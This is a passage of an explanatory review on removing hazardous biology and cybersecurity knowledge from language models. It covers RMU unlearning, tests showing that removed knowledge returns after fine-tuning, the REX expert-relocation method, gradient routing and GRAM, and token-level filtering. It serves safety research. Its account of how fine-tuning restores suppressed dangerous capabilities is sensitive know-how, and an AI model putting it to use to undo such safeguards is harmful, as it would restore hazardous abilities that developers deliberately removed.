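O'Brien and colleagues add that a search tool gives an attacker limited extra help, because anyone who can have a model find a document could also read it. This argument is good if the model only retrieves the document, but weaker if the model can also explain it, reconcile it with others and work out why an experiment failed. The troubleshooting tests suggest that models are becoming good at this. Removal would then work best against people who don't know which documents to supply.

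In cybersecurity, an attacker may need to supply only the program to attack. Li and colleagues warn that removing security knowledge could hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggest giving approved users the unrestricted model. Anthropic similarly limited who could use Mythos Preview and left its cybersecurity skills in the model.

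## Removing knowledge from a trained model

Filtering training data works only before training, so for an existing model developers usually turn to unlearning, which changes the weights to try to remove chosen knowledge. This typically involves a short round of further training and takes far less compute than pretraining again. Most methods adjust weights that the model also uses for other subjects, but the best can bring scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, close to chance with little effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, much of the knowledge often returns when someone trains the model further, so unlearning may have suppressed it rather than removed it.

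### How RMU works

One of the best-known methods is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP. It needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the topic to remove, which for biology means papers that the question writers had used for WMDP. The retain set stands for everything the model should keep. RMU picks a random direction and trains the model so that the running vectors for forget text point that way, while those for other text stay where they were. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give a loss equivalent to this:

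loss = ‖*h* − *cu*‖² on forget text + *α* × ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² on retain text

The double bars stand for the distance between two vectors. Here *h* is the running vector at one chosen layer, and *h*₀ is the vector the original model produces for the same text. The random direction *u* has length 1, *c* sets how far to push, and *α* sets how strongly to protect other text.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10, so the target is (6, 8). A forget-text vector of (1, 2) is at a squared distance of 25 + 36 = 61 from the target, which training is meant to reduce. If the same update moved a retain-text vector from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9), the squared distance between its old and new positions would be only 0.02, but with an *α* of 350 it would add 7 to the loss.

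Li and colleagues found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. The later layers keep their weights but receive vectors they can't use. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

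In an early version of RMU, Li and colleagues subtracted the model's activations for "You are an expert at" some topic from those for "You are a novice at" it, then trained the model to push its activations on the forget text in the resulting direction. A random direction also works, which suggests that RMU succeeds by making the vectors unusable rather than by giving the model a novice's understanding.

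The retain set was general encyclopedia text. Li and colleagues had also collected texts closer to the two subjects, but the method worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, since the model could learn from similar text what it was supposed to forget. As a result, the loss has no term specifically for preserving knowledge of ordinary biology.

RMU works better on some models than on others. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and MMLU performance into one score from 0 to 1. RMU raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, but by no more than 0.01 on three other models of similar size. They found that the best *α* varied widely between models, so poor settings may explain part of the problem.

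### Destroying a fact or blocking access to it

RMU's loss doesn't refer to any particular fact. RMU could leave every fact in place and only stop the model from retrieving it, much as retraining the attention weights did in Peng and colleagues' small network.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal exactly. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has fully removed this fact if the final weights would be the same, apart from random variation in training, if the organization had been founded in 1949.

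Further training should affect blocked facts and destroyed facts differently. A destroyed fact can return only if the new training material states or implies it, and learning it should take about as long as it would for a model that never had it. If the facts are intact but blocked, training that happens to repair access should bring many of them back at once, including facts that are not in the new material.

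RMU's results look much more like blocking. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and another method and found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the original performance. Even without any training, rewording a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation for why erased knowledge can return, based on small networks whose weights researchers can interpret. Erasing a concept changed the weights only slightly, and later training on unrelated material moved them almost straight back toward their earlier values. The format of the new material can matter more than its topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on texts in the same format as the forgotten material restored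 the forgotten answers, even though the texts were about other people or things. Texts about the same people or things in a different format didn't restore them. The texts that restored the answers didn't contain them, so the model must still have had them.

### Telling rebound from relearning

If a model regains removed knowledge after further training, the knowledge may have survived the removal, or the model may have learned it again. A capable model can relearn a subject quickly if the new material covers it. Measuring the speed of recovery doesn't show which happened because, as Deeb and Roger point out, there is no reliable baseline for how long relearning should take.

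*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows that the speed of relearning can be misleading. Researchers edited a small model to remove a memorized secret, then trained it on the secret. The secret came back within one to three steps, depending on which weights they had edited. But the unedited model, which had never lost the secret, took two steps to reach the same threshold. When they trained on background text that left the secret out, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.003 in the edited model and never exceeded 0.016 in a randomly initialized network. A probe could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited model. This suggests that the secret survived, which neither kind of retraining could have shown by itself.

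Deeb and Roger designed a better test. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of various events in the 20th century, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining fifth. As in Peng and colleagues' retraining test, any facts that came back must have survived in the weights. Deeb and Roger calculated:

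recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Retraining both models controls for any benefit from practicing the question format. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for RMU and two other methods, at settings that reduced the model's other performance by no more than 5%. This figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which retains 80% of the original model's advantage over chance. Even so, most of the facts had clearly survived. Unlearning seemed more durable when the researchers had taught the model the facts by fine-tuning, so experiments with invented facts may make unlearning look better than it is.

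Another approach is to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained two models to imitate the same teacher, one starting from random weights and the other from the original pretrained model, then tried to restore the unwanted ability in each. If the model that started from pretrained weights recovers the ability faster, even though both had learned to give the same answers, its weights must have kept something useful. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models allow a similar comparison. Training on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but didn't give the filtered models the missing biology knowledge.

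*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) estimates how much of the forgotten material is still recoverable from a model's activations, using a model trained without that material as the standard. *TULIP* (2026) describes transferring activations from a model that knew a fact into one that had never learned it. Beyond a certain layer, the second model could turn the activations into the right answer as well as the first could. The later layers therefore supply a general ability to read out answers, and unlearning should leave that ability alone and target the earlier layers, where the fact takes shape. The boundary between the earlier and later layers varied widely across inputs, so a method that always edits the same three layers, as RMU does, probably won't suit every fact.

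### Forgetting that takes much longer

Blocked knowledge can disappear if training goes on for long enough. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their output. But they could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

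The same happened when the researchers trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100. For a while it could recover French immediately when training on French resumed, but after about step 100 its representations of French began to break down and it became much worse at relearning the language.

The two kinds of forgetting seem to have different causes. If training keeps pushing a weight in one direction, the weight moves a distance proportional to *ηt* after *t* steps at learning rate *η*. If the pushes are random and partly cancel out, the distance is proportional to *η*√*t*. Tripling the learning rate should therefore move a weight a given distance 3 times sooner if the pushes are steady and 9 times sooner if they are random. Luo and colleagues found that the rules disappeared from the output at the rate expected from steady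 pushes, while the ability to interpret them faded at the rate expected from random ones. They conclude that this slower loss comes from accumulated noise.

This suggests that a developer could destroy dangerous knowledge by training the model for long enough on data that leaves it out. But noise is indiscriminate, so it could also erode anything else that the data no longer covers.

### Whether methods change the right weights

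One possible reason for rebound is that unlearning methods change the wrong weights. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LACUNA* by building models in which they chose where the facts were stored.

Researchers continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with material about 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different 5% of the weights, chosen at random from most of the network. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any of them. The researchers then tested whether an unlearning method could remove the details of people in three groups and keep those of people in the other three.

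Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by how well its changes singled out the weights assigned to the groups it was supposed to forget. They ranked the weights by several measures, such as how far each one moved. For each measure, the score is the probability that a random weight from those groups ranks above a random weight from elsewhere. A perfect method scores 1, and one that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5. They counted each method's best score across the measures.

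SimNPO, which trains the model to assign lower probability to the text it should forget, was the best ordinary method for removing email addresses from the smaller model. Judged by the model's answers, it removed them almost as well as an "oracle" method that knew which weights to change. But SimNPO scored only 0.515 for location, compared with 0.915 for the oracle. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which are supposed to change only the relevant parts of the network, did no better than SimNPO.

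The researchers then trained the models on other people's details and checked how many addresses came back for the 100 people the models had been made to forget. Many came back with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer with SimNPO, and the fewest with the oracle. This supports the idea that changing the right weights makes removal last, but the link wasn't consistent. For phone and license numbers, SimNPO prevented recovery as well as the oracle did, and in one test on the larger model, no phone numbers came back with MemFlex.

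LACUNA's models also differ from ordinary ones because the researchers forced each group's details into a fixed set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model may not store a memory in such a limited area. An unlearning method may then have no precise location to find.

### Confining the changes

In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) looked for the parts of ordinary models that matter most for answering hazardous questions. Their method, LOCUS, pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps the activations of one component at a time between them. A component matters if the harmless activations make the model less likely to answer the hazardous question, or if the hazardous ones have the opposite effect on the harmless question. LOCUS then changes a small share of the weights in the most important components, avoiding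 directions that other tasks rely on.

Across three models, the top 20% of components accounted for 47 to 58% of the total effect, and the top 40% for 70 to 79%, so the knowledge was concentrated but not confined to a few components. Changing 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's weights lowered its average WMDP score from 62.1% to 53.7%. Changing 1% lowered it to 41.2%, and changing 5% lowered it by only another 2.4 points.

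In the main comparison, LOCUS reduced the WMDP score to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on hazardous text by changing weights throughout the network, reduced the score to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Careful targeting clearly limited the side effects, but it did less to keep the model from relearning the subject. When the researchers used several methods to bring models to about the same WMDP score and then retrained them on the subject, the score still recovered after LOCUS, though more slowly than after the other methods.

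As with causal tracing, the components that matter when the model answers a question may not be where it stores the answer. LOCUS could therefore disrupt the most important ways the model retrieves the knowledge while leaving much of it in place.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to create a known location in a model that has already finished pretraining. Their method, REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and works on mixture-of-experts models, where a router chooses which experts process each token. REX has three main steps:

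1. **Copy.** REX counts how often the router chooses each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference and scales down the originals to between 30 and 70% of their strength.
2. **Separate.** Training continues on both kinds of text. General text can change only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Hazardous text can change only the copies. The router learns from both, and extra terms in the loss teach it to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere.
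3. **Delete.** REX removes the copies, then applies a light round of RMU to the experts that remain.

The method deliberately uses catastrophic interference. The original experts continue to train on general text but no longer train on hazardous text, so their hazardous knowledge should fade. The copies already contain this knowledge because they start as duplicates of the originals. In four of the six experiments, including the one on Qwen3.5 and biology, the researchers kept the copies fixed, so the hazardous text trained only the router.

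The separation partly worked. On biology, the copies' share of the routing for hazardous text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. Deleting them lowered Intern-S2's WMDP biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9% on average. But deletion wasn't enough by itself, as the WMDP biology scores show:

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
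|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX, copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| REX, copies deleted and RMU applied | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |

On Qwen3.5, the score fell by 51 points. Copying, separation and deletion accounted for about 20 of those points, and the RMU cleanup for the other 31. On Gemma 4, the cleanup accounted for an even larger share of the drop, and RMU alone produced a lower score than REX.

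Jin and colleagues argue that the copies hold the hazardous knowledge because putting them back into the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. However, the model scored 62.9% without the copies before the cleanup, so the remaining weights must have held much of the knowledge too. The copies may have raised the score partly by letting the model bypass the disruption RMU caused.

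The full process lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. The change of less than 3 points reported in the paper's abstract excludes the losses from the earlier steps, because it compares the cleaned-up model with and without the copies.

### What fine-tuning brings back

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned models treated with REX and nine other unlearning methods on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. They had removed the life-science material from this data, so new learning could not easily explain a large rebound in biology performance.

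In the main version of REX, the developer puts the copies back before fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards. During fine-tuning, the router still sends text related to the hazardous topic to the copies, so deleting them also removes many of the changes this text causes. The researchers also fine-tuned the model without the copies as a control.

| WMDP biology after fine-tuning | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
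|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.0% | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| RMU alone | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the copies | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the copies, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

The main version of REX scored lower than every other usable method on all three models. RMU lost most of its effect on Qwen3.5, while REX's score rose by only about 10 points. REX was much less stable on Intern-S2, where its score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, undoing nearly half of the reduction.

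For a public model, the control may be the more important result, because people who download the model won't have the copies. Qwen3.5's score rose back to 63.0% and Intern-S2's to 64.6%, almost exactly where they had been after deletion and before RMU. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning reversed RMU but couldn't restore the knowledge removed with the copies. Gemma 4 fits this explanation less well, since it stayed about 14 points below its score before RMU.

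If this explanation is right, the version of Qwen3.5 that scored 42.8% may still contain blocked knowledge. Jin and colleagues do not report fine-tuning that model further after the final deletion or trying to retrain it on hazardous material. Its low score indicates how it would perform on release, but further training by someone else might raise that score.

REX rebounded less in cybersecurity, where the original scores were also lower. It lowered Qwen3.5's score from 57.6% to 28.2%, and the score was 27.3% after fine-tuning, compared with 40.6% for RMU. On Gemma 4, REX's advantage after fine-tuning was small, at 34.0% compared with 35.7% for RMU. Without the copies, REX also reached 35.7% on Gemma 4 after fine-tuning.

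### Damage to neighboring subjects

The modest fall in MMLU conceals large losses in the subjects closest to the removed material. For biology, Jin and colleagues separated the ten biology and health subjects from the others, and for cybersecurity they did the same with four computer science subjects. These are the scores before and after REX, without fine-tuning:

| Removed topic and MMLU subjects | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
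|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: biology and health | 86.9 to 66.9 | 88.7 to 68.2 | 81.5 to 59.8 |
| Biology: all other subjects | 81.7 to 79.0 | 84.4 to 83.2 | 73.1 to 70.3 |
| Cybersecurity: computer science | 81.8 to 58.5 | 87.4 to 72.1 | 69.7 to 47.3 |
| Cybersecurity: all other subjects | 82.5 to 81.4 | 85.0 to 84.4 | 74.5 to 72.7 |

Biology and health make up 15% of MMLU questions but account for 57 to 75% of the loss after biology removal. Computer science makes up only 3% of the questions, so its losses barely affect the overall score. Fine-tuning reversed some of the models' losses, bringing Qwen3.5 to 72.8% in biology and health and 65.3% in computer science.

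REX's way of choosing experts probably contributes to the damage. It compares papers on hazardous biology with general educational text from the web, so an expert that handles ordinary cell biology could stand out as much as one that handles dangerous pathogens. Comparing the papers with texts on harmless biology might separate these experts better, although some knowledge would still be useful for both hazardous and harmless biology.

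Li and colleagues had reported that RMU preserves general ability in biology and computer science. Some of the new results support this. When Jin and colleagues applied only their light RMU cleanup to Intern-S2, the model's WMDP biology score fell to 33.3%, but it kept 85.8% in biology and health. Fine-tuning returned the WMDP score to 81.0%. RMU may have spared the neighboring subjects because it left most of the underlying knowledge in place, including the dangerous part. But damage to neighboring subjects doesn't guarantee lasting removal. On Gemma 4, the separately tuned RMU reduced biology and health to 60.4%, about as low as REX did, and the WMDP score still rebounded by 32 points.

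REX also harmed a skill with no obvious connection to its target. After cybersecurity removal, Gemma 4's accuracy on school word problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. Restoring the copied experts raised it to 63.1%, so deleting them caused roughly half of the loss and the earlier steps caused the rest. Those experts may have handled calculation as well as code. Fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 69.9%, close to the original model's 72.2% after the same training. Most of the skill may have survived in the remaining weights, or the model may have relearned it from the instruction data. Jin and colleagues' experiment can't show which happened, because they excluded life-science material from that data but not mathematics.

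## Training models so that dangerous knowledge can be cut out

REX is meant to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model after pretraining. Gradient routing is used during pretraining to control which weights each text can change, so that dangerous knowledge collects in a part of the network that a developer can later delete.

### A batch of general text and a batch of virology

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe the most developed version, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds small extra MLPs, called modules, to every layer of an ordinary transformer, one for each sensitive topic. In the main experiment, the topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. The MLP part of each layer then computes:

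output = core(*h*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*h*) + … + *m*₄ × module₄(*h*)

Here *h* is the running vector, the core is the ordinary MLP, and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The label on each batch of text determines which modules are on and which weights can change:

1. **General text.** The model makes its predictions with the core weights, which include attention as well as the ordinary MLPs, and training updates all of them. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module also takes part and learns, so that the model gets used to working with modules on or off.
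2. **Virology text.** The core and the virology module make the predictions together. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core in only half of these batches. The other three modules stay off.
3. **After training.** The developer deletes the virology module and keeps everything else.

A model with two weights shows why it matters which weights virology text can change. Suppose the model's answer to a virology question is *a* + *b*, where *a* is in the core and *b* is in the module, and the right answer is 1. General text has already brought *a* to 0.2, and *b* starts at 0. Ordinary training on virology text would raise each weight by 0.4, so deleting *b* would leave the answer at 0.6. If virology text can change only *b*, then *b* rises to 0.8, and deleting it returns the answer to 0.2.

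Letting virology text change the core half the time makes the complete model better at virology, but it leaves more of that knowledge in the model after the deletion.

### The first experiments

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of that name. The researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and routed the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland to extra hidden units, which they then deleted. When every such story was labeled, filtering them out of the training data removed the knowledge most lastingly. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, although it made the model worse at other stories.

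In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. The deletion was far from clean, since removing those units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general text. The lasting effect was small. After a short repair on general text and some retraining on two of the biology papers, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on general text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement lowered the biology figure only to 0.17, so the deleted units had held information about more than those words.

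### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

The original method blocked the error signal partway through the network. This disturbed the updates to earlier layers and still let the target text change some weights that the developer meant to keep. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, proposed Selective Gradient Masking, which calculates every update normally and then discards the ones that the text's label forbids. It handles three kinds of text differently:

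| Text | Designated weights take part? | Designated weights change? | Other weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target topic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labeled as general | No | No | Yes |
| Unlabeled | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter).

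Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so they converted each loss into a share of training compute. A score of 5% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% of its full training compute. The calculated shares were:

| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
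| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on other topics because they spent the freed training time on the remaining articles.

Shilov and colleagues argue that their method offers a better trade-off than filtering because it leaves less knowledge of biology at any given loss on other subjects. But they compare their finished model with filtered models that are only partway through training. A developer who can finish training with the weak filter gets a model with slightly more knowledge of biology, and far more of medicine and chemistry, than theirs.

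The model's biology score was also low before the deletion, at 15%. A version that blocked fewer updates scored about 70% with the designated weights in place and 12% without them. That version would be more useful to a developer who wants to offer biologists the complete model and everyone else the reduced one.

The removal was much harder to reverse than unlearning. After RMU, further training on 13 million tokens of biology brought the loss back to that of an ordinary model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens, and the strictly filtered model and the one trained with Selective Gradient Masking each needed 92 million. The masked model started out slightly worse in general, so the researchers also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance. In that comparison, it took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly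 filtered model. Its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially.

### Where unlabeled text ends up

In a training set of billions of documents, some dangerous text will always go unlabeled. This text trains the whole model if developers rely on filtering, but with gradient routing, much of what it teaches is still stored in the weights designated for dangerous knowledge, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

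Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabeled material had leaked into the remaining weights. Larger models leaked less, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish may also be unusually easy to remove, since many of its tokens rarely appear in English, whereas a paper on dangerous pathogens shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology.

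The two-weight model helps explain absorption. Once labeled text has raised *b* to 0.8, the model gets the virology question right whenever the module is on. An unlabeled passage on the same subject then produces no error, so training does not raise *a*. Under filtering there is no *b*, and the same passage would raise *a* toward 1. This explanation requires the designated weights to be active when the model reads unlabeled text. In support of this, Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in an older design that used only one module per layer at a time.

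Another reason so little Spanish leaked into the other weights is that a weight changes most when the unit feeding it is active. Units that have specialized in Spanish respond strongly to Spanish text, labeled or not, so the weights they feed change more. Shilov and colleagues checked this by turning off all masking in a trained model and measuring the update each text would cause, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text mainly changed the designated weights, and English text mainly changed the others. However, the other weights received updates of fairly similar size from both languages, so the researchers suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

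The essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* describes the designated weights as the easiest place for a model to store dangerous facts. It adds that these weights need enough capacity, or the model will store some of the facts elsewhere. One reader replied that earlier layers could learn the same material from error signals passing back through the designated weights. The low leakage of Spanish is evidence against this objection, at least in small models.

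### Several topics in one training run

Selective Gradient Masking has one removable part. GRAM has one for each topic, so a developer can offer different combinations to different users. Roland and colleagues first tested it on 2 million children's stories, using a 26-million-parameter model with modules for four of the 48 story topics. They compared it with three alternatives:

- **Filtering** trains a separate model for each combination of topics.
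- **LoRA** trains one model without the four topics, then trains a small adapter for each topic while the main weights stay fixed.
- **MaxEnt**, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the text it should forget.

The scores again show how much of an ordinary model's training would give the same loss:

| | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
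|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94% | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| Filtering | 96% | 96% | 78% | 87% |
| LoRA | 84% | 93% | 69% | 77% |
| MaxEnt | 96% | 93% | 84% | 98% |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column. It scored 77% on the removed topics, while a model that had never seen those topics scored 78%. Both scores are high because most of what it takes to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English. The effect of removing a topic is clearer in the text that the models wrote. Given an opening in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM continued with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

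The 800-million-parameter experiment used 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of the four sensitive topics. GRAM and LoRA performed about as well as filtering on general text, on the topics they kept and on the topics they removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM and LoRA each needed the compute of one run.

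Retraining mostly undid MaxEnt but not the other methods. But the attack was mild, using about half a million tokens per topic, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to partly restore the removed topics, as it does even after filtering.

Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 configurations, and Roland and colleagues point out that filtering would need 16 training runs to match them. GRAM never trained with all four modules on, but it performed the same on virology with all four as with the virology module alone. LoRA got worse on every topic when all its adapters were active. The published tests cover the model with no modules, with each module alone and with all four, but not with two or three.

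### Larger models and missing labels

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three topics. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. As size increased, the models from all three methods fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed topics. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any topic mainly by learning general English, while larger ones learn more topic-specific knowledge that can't be learned from general text.

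But these scores are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better at the removed topics than smaller ones. The absolute level matters more for safety, because what an attacker can do depends on how much the model knows.

The larger models also resisted retraining better, but the researchers attacked every model with the same amount of text, which was a smaller share of the larger models' original training data. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to a change in how they combined updates from different batches.

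GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering came in a test on 400-million-parameter models where half the training text had no labels. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled text as general, while GRAM trained on it with every module on, updating all the weights. After the deletion, GRAM scored 60% on the removed topics, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA. On general text it scored 96%, slightly below their 99%.

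Absorption predicts this result, but GRAM worked well here only after the researchers cut the modules to an eighth of their usual size relative to the ordinary MLPs. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as dangerous details in a document about something else. If a module is never trained on labeled examples of that kind, it may not absorb the unlabeled ones.

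As of July 2026, Anthropic had not used GRAM in any production model, according to Roland and colleagues, some of whom work there. They had not tested whether the separation survives instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which could teach the core to do what the modules do. They also measured only how well the models predict text, not whether they could answer questions about the removed topics or carry out a harmful task.

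### Filtering documents or single tokens

GRAM's results also depend on the kind of filtering it is compared with. A document filter keeps or discards whole texts. If an article about growing vegetables in water mentions salmonella in one sentence, the filter must either keep that sentence or discard the entire article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping knowledge of biology.

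The experiments tested two versions of token filtering. One keeps medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never processes them. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed the model's performance on biology less than document filtering did.

An ordinary model could match the largest filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute when token filtering used blank markers, and about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. Loss could exaggerate the effect of token filtering, which acts directly on what loss measures, but the token-filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Compared with RMU, restoring medical ability by further training took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering and 1.5 times as many after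 document filtering.

A model can learn to recognize and refuse questions about a dangerous subject even when that subject was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blank markers then refused new health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and rarely refused ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

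| | Effect of target text that the labels miss | Can the developer restore the topic for some users? |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Trains the whole model | Only by training on it |
| Token filtering | Trains the whole model, but the labels can be more precise | Only by training on it |
| Gradient routing | Mostly trains the removable part | Yes, by keeping that part |

Roland and colleagues filtered out whole datasets, so their results don't show whether GRAM would match token filtering. A developer could also combine GRAM with token filtering, since Cloud and colleagues had already routed single tokens. Shilov and colleagues expect their model to be as vulnerable as a filtered one when a user supplies the missing information in the context window.

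### How far the modules resemble a hippocampus

Like the hippocampus, GRAM's modules hold particular material outside the shared weights. But GRAM separates that material using labels on the training text rather than faster learning. Its modules, like Engram's table, learn slowly alongside the rest of the network. GRAM therefore shows that a network can keep such knowledge separate when its training forces it to, but it isn't evidence that ordinary transformers do so by themselves.

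The labels also divide text by topic, not into facts and skills. A module trained on virology papers can learn both the details of a virus and ways of interpreting an experiment. GRAM could also confine Lisp programming, which is largely a skill, to a module. The ability to find software flaws would be harder to confine, since the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Roland and colleagues accept that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to useful ones for any method of this kind to separate.

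In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used a method in which more of the sorting happens during training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 hidden units that were always on, and each article also used its own random set of 100 units from a pool of 8,000 others. The method required identifying each article to the model, but not marking which facts were unique to that article and which appeared elsewhere.

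The network largely learned this during training. When the researchers switched off an article's 100 units and switched on those of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the first article and kept those that other articles also contained. The result was close to that of a model trained without the article. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by interference. Every article changes the shared units, so a fact stored there is constantly disturbed. The article's own units change much less often, so they learn the fact first, leaving the shared units little to learn about it.

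This design is closer to the hippocampus than GRAM is. Only 1.25% of the pool is active for any article, which is within the range Kumaran and colleagues give for the sparse codes of the dentate gyrus and CA3. Two articles share only one or two of these units on average. The design also supports the reasoning behind the prediction that rare facts rely on narrowly used weights. But its designers decided in advance which units would be rarely active, and an ordinary MLP layer has no units reserved in this way.
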